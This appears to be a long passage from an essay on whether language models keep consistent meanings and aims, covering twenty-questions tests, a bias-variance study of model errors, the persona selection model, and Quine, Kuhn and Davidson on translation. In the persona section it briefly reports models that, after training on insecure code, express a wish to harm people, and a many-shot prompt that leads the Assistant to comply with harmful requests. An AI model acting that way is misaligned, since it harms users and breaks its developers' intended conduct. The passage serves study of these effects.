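An argument is much less demanding than these games because its premises are written down. If a model writes "Let E be an editor who rejected the paper", the line is still there ten steps later. But the model may lose anything it left unwritten, such as which reading of an ambiguous sentence it was relying on. Researchers could apply the Hangman method to "She left the company in a strong position" by asking, in many copies of the same conversation, which meaning the model had in mind. If the answers were split, we could learn little from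 the model's explanation in any one copy about what it had meant when it wrote the sentence. Someone checking an argument with a model would do better to have it state its reading before the steps that depend on it.

### Keeping to what is written down

A definition stated at the start of an exchange also remains in the text. A model still has to apply it each time the word comes up, even when the surrounding text suggests a different meaning. For example, Ann might stipulate that "bank" means the riverside, and the discussion might then turn to a loan for a riverside path, where "bank" could be taken to mean the lender.

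Definitions also leave cases open. If Ann defines the bank as the ground within ten metres of the water, someone has to decide whether that means the water in summer or in winter, and then keep to that decision. Huang and colleagues tested a similar ability with a long guessing game. A model had to choose an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant or longer than a guitar. The game ended early if no object on a list of 60 could fit all the answers, for instance because the model had said its object was heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions on average and answered all 250 in 13.5% of 200 games. GPT-4o mini lasted about 41 on average and never answered all 250.

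Losing track of a secret object can't explain most of these failures. GPT-4o reached the end in 21% of games when the researchers told it at every step what the object was, and in 27.5% when they also gave it the correct order of the objects by volume, length, weight, density and hardness. Huang and colleagues take the improvement as confirmation that the main difficulty is holding on to an unstated choice. But even with both the object and the orderings stated, nearly three quarters of the games still ended in contradiction.

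The most likely reason is that the model had to estimate the answers to many of the questions. Each object appears in only one of the five orderings, so a model whose object was a guitar knew where guitars came in order of length but had to judge whether a guitar weighs more than a cat. It had to keep each of these judgements consistent with the earlier ones over 250 questions. A model needs the same consistency when it applies a definition to borderline cases. Most arguments involve far fewer than 250 judgements, though, and GPT-4o is an old model.

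Badola and colleagues included a simpler test of whether a model follows a stated rule. The players take turns choosing words from a list of 500. Each word must start with the last letter of the one before, and no word may be repeated. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had considerably more room for improvement at this game than at twenty questions, even though the rule and all the earlier words were available to them.

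A model can also stick to one reading too rigidly, as some did in Morosi and colleagues' study when they read even the pizza sentence as "if and only if". A good reasoner keeps a reading until the speaker has evidently started using the words differently.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

It is harder to test whether a model keeps the same aim, because an aim may never appear in the text. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for signs of one in models' mistakes. A system that steadily pursues the wrong aim should go wrong in much the same way each time, while one without a steady aim should go wrong in different ways. So they gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the part due to the model's average answer being wrong, and variance is the part due to its answers differing from each other. For numerical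 answers:

average squared error = (average answer − correct answer)² + variance

Take a question whose correct answer is 1.

- One model always answers 0.6. Its error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Since its answers never vary, all of this is bias.
- Another model answers 1 in 60% of runs and 0 in the other 40%. Its average answer is also 0.6, so bias again contributes 0.16. But its error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so the other 0.24 is variance, which makes up 60% of the error.

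Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Their main results use a version of the bias-variance split that is designed for probabilities, and they report similar results with squared error.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on tasks that included multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers then compared different answers to the same question. Answers with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning, but more of their error came from variance.

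This doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent. A model may write more in a particular run because it is already unsure. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The effect of a model's size depended on how hard the task was. Among the Qwen3 models, which ranged up to 32 billion parameters, variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner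 than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

A rising variance share can be a side effect of improvement. If the model that answers 1 in 60% of runs improves to 90%, its error falls from 0.40 to 0.10. Of that 0.10, 0.09 is variance, so the variance share rises from 60% to 90%. This makes it hard to interpret the result about hard questions and larger models as a sign that larger models keep to an aim less consistently. The result about reasoning length is less open to this objection, since models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest.

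Even so, variance is only indirect evidence about intent. A tennis player who aims every serve at the same corner will still miss in different directions, while a stopped clock gives the same answer every time without aiming at anything. Models' responses also vary partly because the software picks tokens at random. Most importantly, Hägele and colleagues compared separate runs, whereas an argument takes place within one. Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently nearly every time, but it could have kept to one aim throughout each response.

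Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Someone who runs an argument past a model several times can therefore expect to catch occasional slips, but not a misreading the model makes every time.

### A constant character

If models don't store intentions between turns, their consistency might come from training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users talk mainly to the Assistant, and its traits largely explain how the system behaves.

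On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests have gone on to express a wish to harm people. A character who slips flaws into other people's code is probably malicious, so this result makes more sense if the models learned about the Assistant's character than if they learned only a coding habit. As the account predicts, the effect disappears when the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code.

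A model might keep the Assistant's general aims, such as being helpful and accurate, but lose a secret word it had picked between one turn and the next. Similarly, a television character can keep the same values for years under different writers, because every writer knows what the character is like. But a writer who takes over halfway through a mystery won't know which suspect the previous writer had in mind unless it's in the scripts or notes.

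The character isn't completely fixed either. According to the persona selection model, training produces a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation narrows the range further. A prompt containing many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests can lead it to comply with the next one. Marks and colleagues also report a finding by Lu and colleagues that emotional conversations can move a model's activations away from the region associated with the Assistant. Shanahan and colleagues had earlier compared the role a model plays to the secret object in a game of twenty questions. In their account, the model never settles on one role, and each exchange only reduces the number of roles that fit.

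A model with a general aim of being accurate can still contradict what it has just written. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It concluded in its chain of thought that this was correct, began its answer by saying it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. Their best guess is that the model represents the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as someone who says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare the model to an actor who has received contradictory stage directions.

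### People are inconsistent too

A defender of models can reply that people also contradict themselves and lose sight of what they set out to show. If sharing a method required perfect constancy, no two people would share one. Hägele and colleagues include a survey in which one group of people ranked various AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how coherent their behaviour is. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. The survey only measures impressions, and people may notice inconsistency more in those they know a lot about, but the defender's reply hardly depends on it.

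The reply works better for aims and long series of judgements than for hidden choices. Few people could answer 250 questions about an object's size and weight without contradicting themselves, but most could remember a secret word for four turns of Hangman. The gap between people and models at Hangman depends largely on what the software saves, and letting the model keep a few lines of notes removed most of it.

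If Ann changes what she means by "bank" partway through an argument, Ben can point to the earlier line where she used it differently, and she has to choose one meaning and redo any steps that relied on the other. He can do the same with a model, since both lines are on the page. But if Ben asks what an unclear line meant, Ann may remember what she had in mind, although people sometimes reconstruct such memories. A model that kept no record of what it meant has to work out an answer from the text, much as Ben could.

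## Whether two conceptual frameworks can be beyond comparison

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of a completely unknown language. When Ben asks Ann which of two things she meant, he can say what the two things are, but the linguist can't even do that. She has no dictionary or interpreter, so she can only watch what people do and listen to what they say. When a rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai!", she writes down "rabbit" as a first guess, because in the speaker's place she would have said something about a rabbit.

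Further tests support the guess that "gavagai" means "rabbit", because people say yes to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is present and no when there isn't one. But Quine pointed out that other translations would pass the same tests. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts still attached to each other, and "gavagai" might mean one of those. Pointing doesn't help, since nobody can point at a rabbit without pointing at part of one.

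The linguist could point at the ears, then at the tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes would suggest that "gavagai" means the whole animal. But to ask the question, she must already have translated the local phrase for "is the same as". If that phrase means "belongs to the same animal as", people would also say yes if "gavagai" meant a part of the animal. She can keep almost any translation of "gavagai" by changing her translations of other words. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, her evidence bears on a whole translation manual, so different manuals can fit all of it equally well. Quine called this the indeterminacy of translation and concluded that there is no fact about which manual is right.

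Quine's linguist has many good translations, and Putnam's rearrangement of what words refer to has a similar result. Two frameworks would be beyond comparison only if there were no good translation between them, so neither argument shows that this can happen. Without a good translation, there would be no common terms in which to say that one reading of the facts was right and the other wrong.

### Planets before and after Copernicus

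The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution talk partly at cross-purposes, because they use the same words with different meanings. One of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* repeats, is "planet". In Ptolemy's astronomy the Earth stands still at the centre, and the planets are the bodies that wander against the background of the fixed stars. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and sorted the same bodies differently:

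| Body | For a Ptolemaic astronomer | For a Copernican |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | planet | planet |
| Sun | planet | not a planet |
| Moon | planet | satellite of a planet |
| Earth | not a planet | planet |

Suppose a Copernican tells a Ptolemaic astronomer that the planets circle the Sun. The Ptolemaic astronomer counts the Sun, but not the Earth, as a planet, so to him the sentence implies that the Sun circles itself and leaves out the Earth's motion, the most startling part of what the Copernican means. He would be right to call the sentence false as he understands it, but he wouldn't have rejected the Copernican's claim. He can't translate that claim word for word because he has no term that covers Mars and the Earth but not the Sun.

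He could instead use a list, such as "Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn circle the Sun." It contains only names he already knows, and the two astronomers disagree about it outright, so their views can be compared. But when astronomers decided that the object William Herschel had found in 1781 was a planet, now called Uranus, anyone who thought of planets as bodies that circle the Sun could infer that it did too, while someone with only the list could not.

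Kuhn called such theories incommensurable, a word he borrowed from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. If a unit fitted exactly m times into the side and n times into the diagonal, Pythagoras's theorem would require n² = 2m², which no positive whole numbers satisfy. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side. Kuhn stressed for decades that incommensurable theories can be compared too. Many readers had thought otherwise, partly because he had written that the two groups of scientists work in different worlds.

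Kuhn later came to think that translation fails only for small groups of terms that people define through each other, while most words keep their meaning across a revolution. In *The Road Since Structure*, a lecture from 1990, he traced the failure to the no-overlap principle, which says that two words for kinds of thing can't apply to the same object unless one kind includes the other. A dog can also be an animal, but it can't also be a cat. If people meet a creature that seems to belong to two separate kinds, as the duck-billed platypus did, they have to redesign part of their classification.

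The Ptolemaic and Copernican meanings of "planet" break this rule. Both cover Mars, but only the Ptolemaic meaning covers the Sun and only the Copernican one covers the Earth, so neither includes the other. A Ptolemaic astronomer therefore can't just add the Copernican kind to his list of kinds. He has to replace part of the list or keep two separate lists.

The local version is more plausible than talk of different worlds, and it leaves the two astronomers with plenty in common. Both can pick out Mars, predict where it will be on a given night, and check the prediction. The check may not settle their argument, because Kuhn also held that scientists can reasonably give different weights to accuracy, simplicity and scope. But two people who disagree about how much simplicity matters can usually explain that disagreement to each other.

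### Davidson's case against separate frameworks

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that the idea of radically different frameworks, or conceptual schemes, makes no sense. He noted that people who believe in them describe them successfully in plain English. Kuhn, for example, described science before a revolution in the language of the science that came after it.

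Davidson began by tying frameworks to languages. People who speak different languages can share a framework if they can translate what each other says, so two frameworks differ only where translation fails. The extreme case would be a language we couldn't translate at all, but then we would need some other way to tell that it was a language.

One suggestion is that a language is whatever organises the world, or organises experience. Davidson replied that people can only organise things that have parts. Someone can organise a wardrobe by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if told to organise only the wardrobe itself. If an alien language sorts things like shoes and rabbits, its speakers pick out many of the objects we do, and we could translate much of what they say.

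Another suggestion is that a language has to fit the evidence. Davidson argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. A framework different from ours would then have to be largely true but untranslatable, and he doubted that we understand truth well enough apart from translation to know what this means. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required an adequate theory of truth for a language to imply a statement like this one for every sentence:

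> "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence. If nobody could translate a sentence, we would have nothing to put there.

A defender of alien frameworks might argue for one through a chain of translation. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians say they can translate Plutonian, which we can't. Davidson answered that we would begin to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnians correctly. This seems to be the weakest part of his case, because one surprising report would be a poor reason to give up translations that had worked for years on every other subject.

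That leaves languages we can translate only in part. Davidson approached them through a problem in interpreting anyone. What people say depends on both what they mean and what they believe, and an interpreter starts out knowing neither. Suppose you and a friend watch a ketch sail past and he admires the "handsome yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place on each.) He may have misjudged the smaller mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he had a clear view, he probably uses the word differently from you.

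An interpreter can get started only by assuming that the speaker is mostly rational and mostly right, which is the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into two assumptions. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons logically and that he believes what she would believe in his position, especially about obvious things. Quine's linguist made the second assumption when she took the speaker to have noticed the passing rabbit. Davidson sees charity as a requirement for interpretation, not a kindness or a guess that might turn out wrong. An interpreter who assumes no agreement can't work out what the speaker means, so she can't identify his mistakes either.

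He argued that evidence can therefore never force us to attribute a difference to someone's concepts rather than his beliefs. When the Ptolemaic astronomer calls the Sun a planet, we can say that he has a false belief about the Sun, or that by "planet" he means anything that wanders against the stars, in which case he is right. Either way, we understand him only because we agree with him about much else, such as which light in the sky is Mars. So we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from our own.

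Davidson refused to conclude that everyone shares one framework. He thought that if we can't make sense of saying that frameworks are different, we can't make sense of saying that they are the same either. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, objects that Davidson's argument in effect makes charity part of a conceptual scheme. The objection has some force, because if all speakers have to be mostly logical and mostly right about nearby objects, they seem to share a small framework.

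### Learning what we can't translate

Kuhn answered that Davidson and Quine had confused translating a language with interpreting it. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982), he claimed that a historian can and must interpret an older theory in a later language, but can't translate it. He believed that, with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can come to understand anything said in another by learning that language. On this view, Quine's linguist is a language learner who will be bilingual if she succeeds, but she may still be unable to say in English everything she has learned to say in the other language.

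As a physics student in the 1940s, Kuhn found passages in Aristotle that seemed to be nonsense, and he couldn't believe that Aristotle had written nonsense. He eventually realised that the Greek word usually translated as "motion" covered growth and decay as well as change of place, and the passages began to make sense. Kuhn looked for a better reading out of charity, as Davidson would have predicted, but he arrived at it by learning a new concept rather than finding a matching English word.

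A defender of Davidson can point out that the previous paragraph explained Aristotle's word in English, and that a language that lacks a word can always add it. But Kuhn thought the added words must be kept separate from the rest of the vocabulary. An English speaker who has learned the Ptolemaic "planet" can't use it alongside the modern one as if both belonged to one classification.

This seems right, but it doesn't prevent comparison. A bilingual astronomer can use each theory's own terms to predict where Mars should appear, then check both predictions against the sky. So Kuhn's reply counts against Davidson's assumption that people can't understand what they can't translate, but it doesn't provide an example of two frameworks beyond comparison, and by the 1980s Kuhn wasn't looking for one.

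Some concepts might be impossible for us to learn. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined people whose mental age never rises above nine, who can talk and reason but could never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. There could likewise be beings with concepts that we could never acquire, however patiently they taught us. Nagel then supposed that only the permanent nine-year-olds existed, and that one of them wondered whether there were truths none of them could understand. We know there would be, so if Davidson's reasoning implies that the child's question makes no sense, the reasoning is flawed.

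We can understand everything the nine-year-olds say, but they can't understand everything we say. Davidson could reply that this is only a partial failure of translation, since they agree with us about rabbits and small numbers. But he mentioned in a parenthesis that he would neglect possible asymmetries, so he set aside the kind of case Nagel needed. *Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* (2009) tries to undermine one of Davidson's two lines of attack, which it identifies as an argument from whether we could verify that another scheme exists. Nagel's example suggests that such an argument is wrong, because our physics would still be physics even if the only other people in the world could never recognise it as such.

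In Nagel's case, one side can compare the two frameworks and the other can't. Likewise, if a machine had concepts that we could never learn, it might be able to check our proofs while we couldn't check some of its.

### Creatures with a different logic

The most extreme difference between two reasoners would be a difference in logic. In the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Gottlob Frege, who invented much of modern logic, imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. He was attacking logicians who believed that the laws of logic describe how people think, and who would therefore have to say that one set of laws holds for us and another for these beings. Frege said he would call the beings' way of thinking a hitherto unknown kind of madness. He thought the laws of logic concern what is true and what follows from it, regardless of what anyone thinks.

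In *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (1992), James Conant finds a tension in Frege's calling the aliens mad. This treats them as thinkers who have got something wrong, but Frege also tended to regard logic as part of what makes anything a thought, and on that view the aliens aren't thinking at all. Disagreement also depends on logic. If we say that herons wade and the aliens say that herons don't, we disagree only because the two statements can't both be true, and that is one of the laws the aliens are supposed to lack. Conant uses Wittgenstein's early work to develop the idea that when we try to imagine such an impossible kind of thought, we only have the impression of imagining something.

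Quine reached a similar result by thinking about translation. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), he considered people who apply all our rules for "or" to the word "and", and vice versa. They would accept "Herons wade and herons sing" as soon as they learned that herons wade. We would translate their "and" as "or" rather than credit them with a strange logic. Similarly, Quine argued that if someone accepts certain sentences of the form "p and not p" as true, their "not" no longer means what ours does. He concluded that someone who tries to deny a logical law only changes the subject.

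This is convincing when the whole pattern of use is switched, but less so for small departures. Intuitionists, a school of mathematicians that began in the early twentieth century, don't accept "p or not p" for every p, because they require a proof of p or a proof of not p. Quine would say that they mean something different by "or" and "not". Perhaps they do, but they and other mathematicians have followed each other's proofs for a century, and both can say which steps are in dispute. A difference in logic can apparently be local, like the difference over "planet", and the two sides can still discuss it.

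If Quine and Davidson are right, anyone who can interpret a model's output as a series of arguments will find that it mostly obeys familiar logic, because otherwise they couldn't interpret it that way. Fallacies don't refute this, since an interpreter can recognise belief bias in a model because most of its other inferences are valid. But the principle of charity is a rule for interpreters, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept all of this and still say that the logic belongs to the reader's interpretation and doesn't prove that the model is answerable to any rule.

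### Ideas that any intelligence might reach

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave a different reason to expect common ground. He argued that every intelligence, wherever it evolved, has limited time, space and materials, so it has to economise and will need ways to represent objects, causes and goals. He also thought that certain ideas are much simpler than any others with similar uses, so anyone who searches long enough will find them.

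Minsky's evidence came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They went through several thousand of the simplest Turing machines, which are abstract computers that read and write symbols by following a fixed list of rules. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most of the others got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all did a form of counting, in which they repeatedly made a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that aliens who explored simple processes would find the same arithmetic we use, because no similar system is as simple and useful. By the same reasoning, they would find plus before quus, because quus needs an extra rule.

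A few thousand machines of one design are a small sample, and which processes count as simple depends partly on the design. Arithmetic is also not much to have in common. A Ptolemaic astronomer counts seven planets and a Copernican counts six, though they add in the same way. Where the linguist counts three rabbits, a speaker who used "gavagai" to mean a rabbit part would count many more. Still, Minsky's argument adds to Davidson's. Davidson held that we couldn't interpret a speaker who shared almost nothing with us, which leaves open whether such beings exist. Minsky gives a reason to think that even beings with no history in common with ours would share a few ideas with us, and we could start interpreting them from those.

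### Answers to a different question

Some replies are perfectly easy to understand and still fail to meet the question. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel tells a story about the American bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest who hoped to reform him in prison asked him why he robbed banks. Sutton said that was where the money was. (In his memoirs, Sutton denied having said it and gave the credit to a reporter.)

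Garfinkel explains the joke by filling in the alternatives each man had in mind. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of earning an honest living. Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, say, sweet shops. His answer may well have been true, but it is irrelevant to the priest's question because he took for granted that he would rob something.

The priest could fix this by asking again and stating the alternative. If the two men's interpretations had been incomparable, asking again wouldn't have helped, because they would have had no shared words for the alternative. So when two parties seem to be talking past each other, one can test for this by spelling out the question in full, including what is open and what is assumed. If the other then gives a different and suitable answer, the problem was irrelevance.

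In disputes between scientific frameworks, too, one side often considers the other's questions irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people at first rejected Newton's theory because it didn't explain what makes pieces of matter attract each other, which followers of Aristotle and Descartes required of any theory of mechanics. Kuhn says that scientists who accepted the theory then dismissed the question as illegitimate, until general relativity offered an answer. Both sides understood the question but disagreed about whether a good theory had to answer it. Such a disagreement is harder to settle than a misunderstanding, but it isn't a failure of translation.

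The same distinction applies to the models that followed the truth table for "if" when asked whether Paul got his money. Their answer would be relevant in a logic exam but is irrelevant to a question about what Mary meant.

### Whether a model has a world of its own

Two philosophers of media have argued about whether language models have a framework separate from ours. In *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024), M. Beatrice Fazi proposed that a model brings the relations between words together into a coherent whole, rather than only recombining scraps of text. She accepted that the model's words don't refer to things outside it, and concluded that it builds "a world" of its own, not a picture of *the* world. Her account draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that a mind gives structure to whatever it experiences.

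Shane Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* (2025), replies with Davidson's argument. He agrees with Fazi that models produce real language, but he thinks that if we can understand their sentences, we have no basis for assigning them to a separate world. His main example is hallucination, in which a model makes up fluent statements. We can recognise that a court case is invented only because we take most of the surrounding text to be about courts, judges and years we know. If the model's output belonged to an entirely different framework, we couldn't pick out its errors.

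Denson admits that models don't fit neatly into Davidson's theory. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, and Denson doesn't think users need to suppose that a model holds anything true. He finds the necessary agreement in the training text instead. The beliefs its writers had about the world still shape the model's outputs as a whole, even though training breaks the link between any one belief and any one output. He describes people as the model's external senses.

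In her answer, *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (2025), Fazi argues that hallucinations are errors only from the human point of view. The model is continuing a text in a probable way, as it always does, and from its side an output is true if it fits the model's own representations. She says that people and models share tokens but not an ontology, a view of what things exist. She compares the encounter to a visit from aliens, who would still approach us from their own world. Both sides would have to build a common space, which would be a third world.

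She also thinks that Denson relies on a poor argument. Like Kuhn, she holds that interpreting isn't the same as translating, and she points out that Kuhn's later thesis was local and allowed for communication. She denies being a relativist. In earlier work she had argued that human and machine representations have no common standard of measurement but that we still need to compare them.

#### What training on human text guarantees

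Fazi is right that the model needn't register a hallucination as a mistake, but a statement can be wrong even if nothing in its source registers the error. A thermometer that reads 30 degrees Celsius in a snowstorm is wrong, even though it cannot detect the error. Denson's argument requires only that the model's sentence have a meaning we can check, as "The court decided this case in 1987" does. It is also unclear why fitting the model's own representations should count as a kind of truth, since a forger's documents can all be consistent with one another and still be false.

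The mismatch Fazi describes is better understood as irrelevance. A user asks which case established a legal principle, but a system trained only to predict text in effect answers a different question, namely what a citation would probably look like at that point. Both questions can be put in plain English, so the two sides aren't beyond comparison. They are closer to Sutton and the priest, who also had different questions in mind. Developers can reduce the mismatch by rewarding correct answers, which makes the question the model is trained on more like the one users ask.

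Denson's claim about training text is too strong if he means that training on human text guarantees agreement. A tiny or barely trained network can learn only from human writing and still produce strings that nobody can interpret. People also write fiction, lies and mistakes, and they seldom write down what is too obvious to mention. The support for charity towards a model comes from its outputs, which turn out to be mostly sensible and mostly true when we interpret them in the ordinary way. Good training on human text makes this very likely, but we have to check the outputs to know that it has happened.

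The check can include Quine's own test for the many current models that take images as well as text. If a model shown various animals produces "rabbit" for rabbits and not for hares or cats, an interpreter has the same sort of evidence that the linguist had for "gavagai". She still cannot rule out that the word means rabbit parts, but Quine thought that we have this doubt about our neighbours too. The part of charity that concerns things like passing rabbits is of little help with a text-only model, because interpreter and model have no surroundings in common.

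So the overlap that Davidson requires exists for most of what good current models write, whatever one thinks about their beliefs, but it doesn't automatically extend to what goes on inside them. Denson himself says that there is no translation between a model's vectors and our words, and finds this no more worrying than the lack of a translation between English and the electrical activity of a brain. That may be too quick, because a model's internal states might encode distinctions that affect its answers and that no English word marks. This would be a local difference of the kind Kuhn described in his later work. A person might be able to learn such a distinction, as Kuhn learned Aristotle's "motion", but Kuhn knew there was something to learn because the text he was reading was full of puzzling sentences.

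## Distinctions that models use and people lack

A distinction that only the model uses may leave no sign in its text, so *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for such distinctions inside the model. In the paper, M is the set of all distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, and X is the rest, whose members the paper calls xeno-representations. Human concepts that the model lacks are outside M. Defining X this way doesn't show that it has any members.

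### Locating a state and saying what it means

Suppose a direction in a model's activations is strong on some passages of text and weak on others, and turning it down changes which words the model picks. Researchers could number the direction, measure it on new passages and predict the effect of altering it without knowing what the passages that activate it strongly have in common. Pierucci and colleagues call this "designation" and separate it from "interpretation", which means saying in human terms what distinction the direction encodes. Astronomers similarly timed the pulses of the first known pulsar in 1967 before they knew what kind of object it was.

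Researchers can measure a state in a model without showing that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond and working out from the ripples which word they spelled. The ripples carry that information even though the pond doesn't represent the word. So Pierucci and colleagues want three kinds of evidence for a xeno-representation: researchers can find the state repeatedly in different contexts, altering it changes what the model does, and labels for it fail or keep changing while the state stays the same. The third kind is the weakest, because labels can also fail when researchers haven't tried hard enough or when the state mixes several familiar concepts.

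A xeno-representation captures a distinction that people have no concept for, so it would remain untranslated even if the model reported everything it could about it. A state that a model can't put into words needn't be a xeno-representation, because people may already have the concept. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on a representation of line length to break its lines at the right place. It wasn't reporting that representation, but people have a concept of line length.

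So far, researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside models. Pierucci and colleagues compare the lack of unfamiliar ones to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. They suggest that the search method is the cause, since researchers usually choose a human concept, such as truth or refusal, and then look for it. That is a good reason not to treat the lack of examples as evidence that models use only distinctions people have, but it isn't evidence that they use others.

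It is also unclear how foreign a representation has to be. Pierucci and colleagues first present the idea as going beyond anything people could grasp once it was explained, but they end by hoping for "eventual semantic understanding" of some of these states. One of their hypothetical examples is a state that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a certain letter. It would be odd for a model to track this, but anyone could understand it, and they admit that people could describe it completely.

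It is easy to confuse having no word for a distinction with lacking the concept or being unable to learn it. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. English speakers, who use "blue" for both, can still see the difference and quickly learn the two words.

### The argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a model has more possible distinctions than people could ever describe. They treat activations as exact numbers, so a network has infinitely many possible states, and they count any set of states as a property. A description, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols. In principle, a single numbered list could include all such strings, starting with the shortest. But no numbered list can include every property, because Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can include every subset of an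 infinite set.

Let d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on be the descriptions that pick out properties, and let z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on be some of the states. The table shows which states have which property:

| Description | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | **yes** | no | no |
| d₂ | no | **no** | yes |
| d₃ | yes | yes | **yes** |

Reversing each answer on the diagonal gives a property that z₁ lacks, z₂ has and z₃ lacks. It differs from the property d₁ describes at z₁, from the property d₂ describes at z₂, and so on down the list, so no description on the list matches it. Since the list contains every description, some properties have no description.

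The proof is sound, but it is about possible properties, nearly all of which are arbitrary collections of states that no model uses. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and call it an empirical question whether trained models contain any xeno-representations.

The argument also applies to too many things. If we treat neural activity as exact numbers, any brain, including the describer's own, has more possible properties than anyone can describe. The same is true of a mercury thermometer, because there are more sets of temperatures than there are descriptions. Nobody concludes that a thermometer has concepts beyond our understanding, so the argument doesn't establish any difference between models and people.

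Any distinction that an actual model uses has a finite description, though it might run to millions of pages. A model's network is a finite list of numbers, each stored to a limited number of digits. We can therefore describe the distinction by printing the part of the network that computes it and adding "the states for which this calculation gives more than zero".

For real networks, then, the argument is about the length of descriptions, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. A property assigns a yes or no to every state, so a network with N possible states has 2ᴺ properties. A toy network with ten on/off units has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. A list of 1,024 bits, one for each state, can specify any of them. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁴ strings of 1,003 bits or less, so fewer than one property in a million has a description even 21 bits shorter than the full list. Most properties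 of the toy network therefore have no useful summary. But the properties that training produces aren't a random sample, because a network has to use the same distinctions on many different inputs. Only research on trained models can settle whether those properties have summaries that a person could follow.

### Patterns that people can't see

The best-known candidates come from image classifiers, which are networks trained to name what is in a picture. Researchers have known since about 2013 that changes too small for people to see can make a classifier give a different answer. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that this behavior, which many had taken for a defect, often came from the networks responding to real patterns that help predict the right label but that people don't notice.

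"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that gives each picture x a number. Let y be +1 if the picture shows a cat and −1 if it doesn't. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, since its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an opponent makes whichever small, allowed change to each picture lowers y × f(x) the most. Suppose f is 0.2 for every cat and −0.2 for everything else. The average is 0.2, so the feature is useful, and its sign matches the label on every unaltered picture. But if an allowed change too small to see can move f by 0.5 in either direction, the opponent can lower the average to 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the feature isn't robustly useful.

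Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks learn from such features by building a training set that looked mislabelled. They changed each picture very slightly so that an existing network put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. In one version, a fixed rule matched each original class to a new one. For example, birds might be labelled "cat" and cats "deer", so every picture labelled "cat" would look like a bird to a person. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones.

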